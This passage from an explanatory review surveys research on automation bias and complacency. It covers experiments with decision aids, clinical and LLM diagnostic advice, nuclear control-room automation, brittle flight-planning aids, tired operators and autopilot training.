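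Seeing the aid fail once also made a difference, as failures in training had. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses also rated their trust in the aid. After an early failure, their trust dropped sharply and then slowly recovered. Even as it recovered, they kept opening about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had seen no failure, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for recording what people check.

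### Is wrong advice worse than no advice?

The aid in Skitka's experiment failed to give advice several times and gave wrong advice several times, so the students could learn to expect both errors. For an operator of a highly reliable aid, the first failure matters more. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the two kinds of error at the first failure. Some earlier experiments on decision aids had led participants to expect one kind more than the other, which made the comparison unfair.

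Participants managed a simulated process by hand or with a decision aid. When the aid worked, they diagnosed faults faster and more accurately than by hand, and had a lower workload. After several trials of perfect advice, the aid unexpectedly gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

People took longer and were somewhat less accurate when the aid gave no advice, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This is perhaps because people who get no advice realise they have to diagnose the fault themselves, while those who get wrong advice already have an answer that looks complete.

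The result applies to an aid whose absence people can notice, because participants in this experiment had to diagnose the problem with or without advice. Someone who relies on an alarm to learn that a problem exists may not notice when it fails to sound, as happened on the Royal Majesty. Wickens and colleagues also point out that studies of alarms had found false alarms to be more troublesome than misses. That pattern looks the same but may have a different cause. People can learn to ignore an alarm after repeated false alarms, whereas participants here believed a single piece of wrong advice.

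Wickens and colleagues recommend that a decision aid show when it has low confidence in its advice. Wrong advice normally comes with no cue for the operator to check it, and this would provide one. It would not help when the aid is wrong without indicating low confidence, as the display on the Royal Majesty was.

### When it pays to follow the aid

All these experiments count the cases in which people followed bad advice. Judging whether people were wrong to rely on the aid also requires counting the cases in which it helped them. Suppose, for illustration, that an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a person working alone is right in 850.

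| | Cases | Right answers, always following the aid | Right answers, judging alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is right | 950 | 950 | 807.5 |
| The aid is wrong | 50 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 850 |

Someone who always follows the aid gets 100 more answers right overall than someone judging alone. But in the 50 cases where the aid is wrong, they get no answers right, while someone judging alone would get about 42.

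The figure of 42 assumes that the person's errors are independent of the aid's, so the person has the same 85% chance of being right whether the aid is right or wrong. That often won't be true. If a blurred image misleads both, the person will get fewer than 42 right. If the aid fails on something anyone would recognise, the person could get close to 50.

Ideally, an operator would accept the right advice and reject only the wrong advice. Suppose that there are just two possible answers, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one. If *h* is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects and *r* is the share of right advice that the operator rejects by mistake, then the number of right answers is

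950(1 − *r*) + 50*h*

This is better than always following the aid only if 50*h* is greater than 950*r*, which means *h* must be more than 19 times *r*. An operator who catches 85% of the wrong advice must therefore reject less than about 4.5% of the right advice for the checking to improve the results. With a very good aid, even a fairly skilled person can easily make the results worse by overruling it.

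This counts every error as equally serious. If mistakes do much more harm in the 50 cases where the aid is wrong, relying on one's own judgement can be better despite the lower score. In this example, a right answer in those cases would have to be worth at least 3.4 times as much as a right answer in the others.

It isn't irrational to follow an aid that is usually better than oneself, even though this occasionally leads to an error. The students in the experiments had less justification for following wrong advice. Skitka's participants knew that the gauges were always right, and the AutoCAMS readings unambiguously contradicted the false diagnosis. By taking a little time to check, they could have rejected the wrong advice without rejecting much of the right advice.

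### One model for complacency and bias

Complacency research grew out of studies of monitoring tasks, while automation bias research grew out of studies of decision-making, and the two remained separate for years. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined them in one model that links them through attention.

1. The aid's properties, such as its reliability and how consistent it is, combine with the operator's attitudes and experience to create a *complacency potential*, a readiness to rely on the aid without checking.
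2. The situation affects whether the operator acts on that readiness. With other tasks to do, attention moves away from the aid and from the evidence needed to check it.
3. The operator then looks at less of that evidence, or looks at it without taking it in, and so knows less about the real state of the system.
4. If the aid is right, this does no harm and saves effort. The operator learns that checking was unnecessary, which strengthens the readiness to rely on the aid.
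5. If the aid misses a problem, the operator may make an omission error. If it gives wrong advice, the operator may make a commission error. An operator who finds out about the failure then becomes more careful.

The model explains why people can be badly prepared for an aid's first failure after it has performed well for a long time. It also explains why complacency and automation bias so often occur together, since both begin with the same shift of attention. The 2012 experiments support much of the model. Nearly all the commission errors in the second experiment came from incomplete or inattentive checking, and one early failure made people more careful for the rest of the session.

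But the same experiment gives little support to the fourth step. If each success makes people more careless, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have followed the false one more often than those who had seen five. Overall, five of 44 followed it after seeing 20 correct diagnoses, and six of 44 after seeing five. Trust rose at first in the group that had seen no failure, but errors did not increase with it. Carelessness may need more than a couple of hours to develop, and might do so over months in a real job. Manzey and colleagues give this as a limit of their laboratory work.

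The model also makes no numerical predictions about how many people will follow a given piece of wrong advice or how long an operator will remain careful after a failure. Manzey and colleagues cite AutoCAMS experiments in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a false diagnosis. The model lists factors that might account for this range, but nobody could have used it to calculate either figure beforehand. Employers also can't use it to identify which operators will make the errors. Most students in the second experiment who had never seen the aid fail still rejected the false diagnosis, even though their checking was often incomplete.

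Inattention doesn't explain why someone who understands the contrary evidence would still prefer the aid's answer. Such cases were rare when well-trained students had unambiguous readings. They may be more common when the evidence is open to interpretation, because a person in doubt then has a reason to defer to a good aid. Researchers have not agreed on what automation bias is. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses accounts of it as a mental shortcut and as excessive trust.

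### Wrong advice in the clinic

Decision aids can mislead professionals too. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. A decision aid helped the pilots when its advice was accurate, but when the advice was wrong, they did worse than pilots without an aid. This was mainly because they followed the advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it didn't fit.

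Doctors now face a similar problem with AI systems, often with evidence that is harder to read than a gauge. In an early example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got about 20% right and the very experienced ones about 45%, so experience gave only partial protection.

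*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

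Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, while those who received advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the drop in the affected cases was about twice as large.

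The trial shows that this training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so the 14 points combine the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given. Physicians working alone might also have scored below 84.9%.

Comparing people's answers with their own unaided ones avoids that problem. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI advice. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct initial assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent,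 though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The 7% rate is much lower than the mammography results might suggest, but Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating, including those that a radiologist might have made alone, while Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues counted only correct answers that people gave up.

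## More automation, and performance when it fails

Most of the aids in the previous section gave advice and left the action to a person. Others also choose the action and carry it out, which saves the operator more work but leaves more to take over when they stop. Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and lowers workload in routine conditions, but makes performance suffer more when the automation fails.

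### Losing track of the situation

One proposed cause is a loss of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what a system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. After the expert system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and this slowing was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

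Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had gone from actively using information to passively receiving it. This differs from complacency, because an operator could look at every display and still understand less than someone who had to make the decision.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared four aids in a simulated military task, in which 18 participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information, while the other three also recommended decisions. Reliable help made participants faster. When an aid that was right 80% of the time made an error, accuracy fell more if the aid was one of the three that recommended decisions. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, the kind of aid made no difference to how much accuracy fell. People presumably learn not to rely on recommendations that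 are wrong 40% of the time.

Professionals can also perform worse when they rely on imperfect automation. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but did significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. The experiment varied the aid's reliability, not its degree of automation, so it can't show whether more automation makes failures worse.

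### Combining 18 experiments

Experiments that varied the degree of automation were mostly small, and their results conflicted. In the AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, for example, students who had received more automated help tended to do worse when they went back to managing faults by hand, but other researchers found no such effect. In 2014, a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. Most participants were students, but three experiments used experts in realistic simulations.

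The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, counting manual work as zero. For example, software that recommends a treatment ranks above software that only diagnoses the patient, because it covers a later stage of the task. There was no agreed way to rank a system with a lot of authority at an early stage against one with little authority at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

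They also ranked the conditions by result, giving tied ranks where the original experiment had found no significant difference. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that uses only the order of the conditions. With an allowance for ties, its formula is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *B*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. *A* is the number of pairs not tied in automation, and *B* is the number not tied in results. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and performance is best at the highest and equal at the other two. Two of the three pairs agree and the third is tied in results, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. A value of +1 would mean that every step up in automation improved the result.

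| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

There is good evidence that more automation improves performance in routine work. Fewer experiments tested performance after the automation fails, and five of them found that more automation made it worse. The finding that more automation reduces workload is weaker than the paper suggests, because its test statistic of 1.28 is below the listed significance threshold of 1.36. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments but rose in two, including one reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999). Research on partly automated cars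 is also divided. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some studies in which automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload and others in which workload was about the same as in manual driving.

The meta-analysis measured situation awareness with direct tests of what people knew, but it also counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness. Those errors can have other causes, so they can't by themselves show that lost awareness is why people cope badly with failures.

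Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the point at which more automation does greater harm to performance after a breakdown. In six experiments where the automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action, the average correlation between the amount of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them.

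This result is the most useful one for a designer, but also one of the least certain. The researchers looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, and only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's research group, seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Their advice to keep operators at least somewhat involved in choosing and carrying out actions is still reasonable where those operators may have to take over. They did not endorse the older advice to choose a medium degree of automation, because they found no degree below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

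### When more automation pays

Even if the trade-off is real, a higher degree of automation can be the better choice when failures are rare enough. Let *g* be the gain in each routine case, *l* the loss in each failure, and *p* the proportion of cases in which the automation fails. The average benefit per case is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*

This is positive as long as

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*)

If automation gains 10 points of performance in a routine case and loses 60 in a failure, it is a net benefit as long as it fails in fewer than 10/70 of cases, or about 14%. But these points may understate the harm of a failure. If much more is at stake when automation fails, and each failure therefore counts 50 times as much, the loss becomes 3,000 and the limit drops to 10/3,010, or about 0.3%.

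The same formula can compare two degrees of automation if it uses the extra gain and the extra loss. The table adds an aid that only analyses information. In this invented example, its gain is 6 points and its loss is 10.

| Choice | Gain | Loss | Pays below this failure rate | If failures weigh 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aid that chooses the action, rather than working by hand | 10 | 60 | 14% | 0.33% |
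| An aid that only analyses, rather than working by hand | 6 | 10 | 38% | 1.2% |
| An aid that chooses the action, rather than one that only analyses | 4 | 50 | 7.4% | 0.16% |

At a failure rate of 10%, if failures are given no extra weight, both aids outperform manual work, but the aid that only analyses performs better than the other. Comparing each aid only with manual work would not show this difference.

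The calculation is hard to use in practice. A buyer would need to see about 900 cases in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.33%. People also check an aid less as it becomes more reliable, which may increase the loss from each failure. The meta-analysis can't supply the missing numbers, because its correlations show the direction in which performance changed but not by how much.

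### A test with nuclear operators

The sharpest challenge to the trade-off came from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who work on automation in nuclear control rooms. Their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", listed simulator experiments going back to 1997. In their reply to Kaber, they had based their doubts partly on the view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the model and argued that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

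Jamieson and Skraaning then reported a direct test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of an entire nuclear plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. Eight crews worked under all four conditions.

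The crews first spent about 30 minutes opening and closing 16 small valves that control the relief valves. One of the small valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crews had to close another valve to block it. The experimenters then added a second problem, such as a leak, and later an automatic reactor shutdown. Each time, the plant needed the pressure relief system again, so the crews had to return to the stuck valve.

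More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure, and it had no reliable effect on workload. Situation awareness rose, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the model to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve failed, while the procedure system that the experimenters had automated kept working as intended. More help from a working system might well make a broken valve easier to manage. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether routine performance and performance during a failure moved in opposite directions.

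They also disputed the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues thought more weight should be given to the operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop", which became worse as automation increased. Finally, eight crews might have been too few to reveal a real difference in performance.

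In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much more statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They also complained of a double standard, because the meta-analysis had accepted errors as an indirect measure of situation awareness. They later suggested that unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation could explain the operators' ratings.

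The larger analysis mostly answers the complaint about too few crews, but the objection about the kind of failure is harder to dismiss. The stuck valve kept the procedure system from going on to the next step, because the conditions for that step were not met, and the crew lost the system's help at an awkward moment. But the crew received no wrong instruction, and people generally cope better when an aid stops helping than when it gives wrong advice. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that more automation worsens performance in every kind of failure, but it does not show what would happen if a highly automated procedure system gave a crew a wrong instruction.

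### What counts as a failure

The dispute was partly about the meaning of "automation failure". In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers defined it either too narrowly, as a breakdown in the automation itself, or so broadly that it covered any unexpected behaviour. They reviewed three aviation events that a narrow definition can't account for, and proposed a taxonomy based on how things go wrong.

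| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Part of the automation breaks, loses power or has faulty programming | An aid for air traffic controllers misses a conflict for no visible reason |
| Systemic automation failure | Connected parts fail together, or the automation works as built in a situation outside its design case | A sensor feeds false data to an aircraft's automatic controls |
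| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit what people can see, understand or do | The automation enters a mode that the crew did not expect |
| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of poor training, workload or design | A pilot switches off an automatic function by accident |

Skraaning and Jamieson kept the last category apart from the other three, which they saw as problems that automation itself creates for people. A single accident can fit more than one category. The Royal Majesty's autopilot followed positions that the receiver had marked as invalid, which is a systemic failure. But the receiver marked them in tiny letters on a screen in another room, which looks more like an interaction breakdown.

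Their main complaint was that experimenters usually make automation stop or go wrong without explanation, whereas failures at work often have a cause that operators could discover. When an aid fails at random, its user can only learn how often it fails. But an operator who knows that ice can block a sensor has a reason to be suspicious in cold weather, and experiments with random failures can't measure how much that knowledge helps. These experiments may therefore make operators look more helpless than they would be at work. They could also make failures look too easy, since a false reading that spreads through several systems is much harder to diagnose than a blank screen.

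In one of the fifteen commentaries published alongside the article, Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures in 93 experiments on vehicle automation. They found that 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes of operation and only two involved systemic failures. This supports the complaint that experiments cover too narrow a range of failures, but it contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion that researchers studied almost nothing but sudden, unexplained loss of automation.

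Loft, a psychologist who studies automation in defence and air traffic control, admitted that his own experiments had the same weakness. He agreed that failures should depend on context, but thought the categories overlapped and did not predict how operators would respond to each. He also recommended Bayesian statistics for the earlier dispute because, unlike conventional significance tests, they can measure how strongly the data support the absence of an effect.

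In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a different classification, based on how people and automation interact. It has four classes: basic failures, failures caused by the design, failures of coordination and failures of the wider system. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that researchers should study how the whole system of people and machines responds. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, saw benefits in having several definitions, and also worried that the wording of the taxonomy might lead people to blame operators.

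Mumaw questioned whether human factors specialists should concentrate on classifying failures. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), he argued that their primary job is to make sure the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and an accident still follows. NASA slides on the lumberjack effect similarly present transparency, meaning that operators can see what the automation is doing and why, as a way to reduce the problems failures cause. Jamieson and Skraaning were less enthusiastic about transparency and thought it better to find out which kinds of failure recur before deciding how to prevent them.

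In their rejoinder, they revised the taxonomy and reworded parts of it to avoid blaming operators. They declined requests from Endsley and others to make it show causes and effects as well, because they had designed it to help experimenters build realistic scenarios. They also defended their nuclear experiment at length after Endsley renewed the criticism of it, and pointed out that none of the commentators had defended the usual laboratory failures as realistic.

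That agreement doesn't settle whether the trade-off holds in complex work. Realistic failures might harm performance more than laboratory ones, or not at all, and the taxonomy includes no prediction about this. Skraaning and Jamieson say that they are using their current experiments to test whether systemic failures make work harder for nuclear operators at all, and will look for remedies after that.

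How operators perform when automation fails matters more now that companies are planning new reactors. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation as advanced reactors approach deployment. Another recent paper, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, examines how different levels affect workload and trust in a simulated plant. Measuring workload and trust can't replace testing what operators do after a failure, because crews in the earlier nuclear experiment felt more out of the loop with more automation but handled the stuck valve no worse.

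## Situations an aid was not built for, and tired or overloaded operators

Researchers call an aid *brittle* when it works as built but gives bad advice in situations it was not designed for. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) gives several causes. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, simplify the task on purpose to save time or money, misjudge how their system will behave, or make mistakes in building it. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, and experiments with airline pilots have tested how well this works.

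### Planning a route around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing an aircraft's route in flight. Ten pilots used each of the tool's three versions. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route from point to point on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. In the constraints version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had all of these features and also suggested a route as soon as the computer detected a problem with the original route.

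All the pilots planned the same four flights in the same order. The tool's one serious gap was that its route search treated the weather forecast as certain.

The researchers chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose this gap. Storms lay across the original route, and the pilots could go around them to the east or the west. The eastern route ran between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. But the forecast showed a clear path between them, so the computer proposed this more dangerous route when a pilot set its limits to no turbulence and no rain. It proposed the better western route only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

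One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten with the constraints version and four of ten with the automatic version. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for these figures. If the version made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between one and four would occur in that direction about 15% of the time. Smith also drew on results from 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, and concluded that an early suggestion from a brittle aid can strongly influence people to make a poor decision. The pilots' choices on this flight are too few to establish that by themselves.

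### What a suggestion does to the search

The first flight gives better evidence of how the tool changed the pilots' thinking. All 30 went north of a line of storms. Of the 20 whose computer could propose a route, 18 took the proposed route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed further north.

Layton and colleagues thought both routes reasonable, but the pilots had reached them in different ways. Sketchers built their routes one leg at a time, and zoomed in on the map to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north for longer. They saw that the direct leg ran close to the storms, which led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and decided that it looked fine. Four of the ten sketchers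 worked out routes on both sides of the storms, and none of the other 20 pilots did.

Seeing a complete route seems to have been enough to narrow the pilots' search. Pilots who had to ask the computer for a route searched just as narrowly as those who received one automatically, so an early suggestion can't be the whole explanation.

On the third flight, the pilots with automatic suggestions searched more widely than the others. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots with the constraints version. Several produced the western route but rejected it only because the forecast included moderate turbulence towards the end. They then fell back on the computer's eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. These pilots had not accepted the suggestion blindly, and Layton and colleagues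 considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation of their choice.

Removing the suggestions would not solve the problem either. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion, by picking each next point separately and never comparing whole routes. Another sketcher flew all the way round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while 19 of the other 20 pilots took the better northern route.

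Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them, or that it could warn pilots when a route passed close to a developing problem. They also cautioned that pilots might focus on the routes offered and miss a better one.

### Why this differs from a breakdown

In the AutoCAMS experiments, a careful student could catch a false diagnosis because other readings contradicted it. Nothing in the flight planner contradicted the eastern route, and checking its turbulence and rain figures would only have confirmed the plan, because they came from the same forecast. The map showed how close the route came to the storms, but to see why that mattered, pilots had to know already that summer thunderstorms in Texas are hard to predict.

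The planner also couldn't have warned them by showing low confidence, as Wickens and colleagues recommend for decision aids, because it had no measure of the forecast's uncertainty. Designers can add such a measure once they know it is missing, but brittleness often comes from gaps they don't know about. An operator who calls a play that only partly fits the situation may also get no warning, since the play may run exactly as planned.

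### An aid that ignored the traffic

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested an aid with a different gap. They asked 32 professional pilots to choose an airport to divert to in three simulated incidents. A tablet beside the simulator listed the surrounding airports with their weather, runways and distance. Eight pilots had only this list, and another eight also received up to three recommendations when the incident began. A third group saw coloured highlights on possible problems at each airport, starting in normal flight, but received no recommendations. The fourth group had highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

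In the last incident, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without taking traffic into account. Other flights bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and when this happened in real life, Hanover filled up. Four other pilots who had helped prepare the study raised the issue without prompting, and the researchers told all the participants that the aid considered only what was in the table.

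| Help on the tablet | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights from normal flight onwards | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant (one-sided *p* = 0.02). The other two groups did not differ reliably from the pilots with only the list, and the numbers are too small to show whether either design was safer than recommendations alone.

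The highlights could mislead pilots too. They marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots knew these runways were safe, but many found the red hard to ignore, and one gave it as the reason for considering Hanover. Pilots without highlights hardly mentioned the wet runways.

In the group with recommendations, the two pilots who thought of the traffic had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. This suggests that thinking before looking at the aid's answer helps, although the more careful pilots may have been the ones who chose to work that way.

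Zhang and colleagues called their aid AI, but it was a scoring formula they had tuned by hand, and they knew exactly what it left out. A machine-learning system picks up patterns from examples, so the situations it is built for depend on what those examples covered. A medical scan from an unfamiliar type of scanner might fall outside them even if nobody decided to exclude such scans. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model can also be wrong with high confidence.

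Their experiment doesn't show how people cope with that problem. Neither do the mammography study and the trial with physicians in Pakistan, because the researchers planted the wrong advice. A direct test would give people a real model's advice on cases that resemble its training data and cases that don't, and compare how often they caught its mistakes in each.

### Tired operators

The operator's state can also make conditions less than ideal. In an AutoCAMS experiment with 32 engineering students, tired participants relied on the aid less and checked it more, contrary to what one might expect.

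Each student completed a daytime session and a session from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students diagnosed and managed faults by hand in the first and last blocks and had an aid in the middle three. For half of them, the aid only diagnosed the fault. For the rest, it also carried out all the steps for managing the fault once the student approved them. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was not perfect. It gave its first wrong diagnosis late in the second session, which was the night session for half of the students and the daytime session for the others.

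| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings opened before ordering a repair | 92% | 97% |
| Time taken before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The first two rows compare the same students in both conditions. The last row is weaker evidence about tiredness because it compares different students, whose sessions came in a different order. But the amount of checking helps explain who made the error. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, the seven daytime students who followed it opened about 62% of the necessary readings on average, while the nine who caught it opened all of them.

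With the extra checking at night, students reported more effort and were slower at the side task of clicking on a symbol. They became slower still as the night went on.

The more automated aid helped students diagnose faults as quickly at night as by day, whereas students with the simpler aid were slower in their first aided block of the night. But in the last block, when students worked without an aid, those who had used the more automated one found it harder to return to manual work at night than by day. The evidence for these differences between the aids is borderline.

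A likely explanation is that people who feel tired put more effort into their main task and let smaller ones slip. The students knew they were tired, rating their sleepiness at 4.7 out of 7 on average at night, compared with 2.4 by day. Checking may also have helped them stay awake. But this was one night in a laboratory, and the results may not apply to someone worn down by months of night shifts, or to an operator whose other duties are too urgent to neglect.

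### Overloaded operators

The 1993 experiment with engine gauges showed that an overloaded operator has little attention left for extra checking. Zhang and colleagues recorded how pilots dealt with time pressure.

When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots tended to consider only the first airport on the list. After an engine failure, which was less urgent, they more often compared the first few. When Hamburg closed and there was no hurry, nearly all of them looked for their own options. Several pilots said in interviews that urgency had made the difference, but the incidents also differed in other ways and always came in the same order.

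Considering only one airport did little harm in the heart-attack case. The nearest airport was Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including nearly all of those who had only the list. The mistakes about Hanover came in the incident with no time pressure, so an aid can mislead people even when they aren't rushed. This is consistent with the pathology experiment by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, in which time pressure did not make experts abandon correct answers more often.

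Recommendations alone didn't make decisions faster in the heart-attack case, because pilots still had to check them. Pilots who had also used the highlights beforehand decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. An aid that helps operators prepare before an emergency may therefore be more useful than one that appears only when the emergency begins.

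### Learning with an autopilot

Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the practice they need to take over. An experimenter can control exactly how much practice beginners get. In *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, Blitch (2012) taught 20 students to fly a simulated Predator, a military drone.

The students practised three manoeuvres, making 20 one-minute attempts at each: first slowing down while holding course and height, then turning 180 degrees, then descending in a straight line. During the turns, an autopilot controlled the throttle and the pitch of the nose for half the students, who only had to steer. The other half controlled everything themselves. All the students then made five landings by hand, a new task that included two descending turns.

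The students who had used the autopilot strayed further from the correct angle of descent, with an average error of 186 on the simulator's scale, compared with 124 for the others. The two groups did not differ reliably in how well they followed the correct path over the ground. Missed practice would explain this pattern, because the autopilot had handled height and speed while the students steered. By the fifth landing, the errors were 132 and 111, and the difference was no longer reliable. No student ever landed well enough to meet the simulator's standard.

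The groups may not have been equally skilled at the start. On the first manoeuvre, before anyone had used the autopilot, the fully manual group met the standard on an average of 5.7 of 20 attempts, and the other group on 1.3. Blitch treated the groups as equivalent because this difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten students in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference in ability.

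The experiment also concerns skills that people never acquired, whereas Bainbridge worried mainly about experienced operators losing theirs. Blitch suggested that the autopilot group had missed the chance to practise coordinating all three controls during a turn. They did no worse than the others on the straight descent that followed, so neither they nor an instructor would have had reason to suspect a problem until they tried to land.

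Blitch had set out to repeat an experiment by Clegg and colleagues in which beginners ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurising plant. Automation helped them at first, but its advantage faded as they gained experience. When the researchers removed it for the final test, people performed worse if it had come on automatically during their training. Reducing the automation gradually did not prevent this.

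### What operators can notice

Operators have a good chance of noticing some departures from the design case, while others give them almost nothing to go on.

| Departure | What could alert the operator |
|---|---|
| The aid stops giving advice that the operator expects | The missing advice |
| The aid's advice conflicts with other readings | The conflict, if the operator looks at the readings and takes them in |
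| The aid leaves out something that matters | Only the operator's own knowledge of the situation |
| The operator is tired | Usually the feeling of tiredness |
| The operator lacks practice | Often nothing, until a task requires the missing skill |

The first row doesn't cover an alarm that fails to sound, which an operator may not notice.

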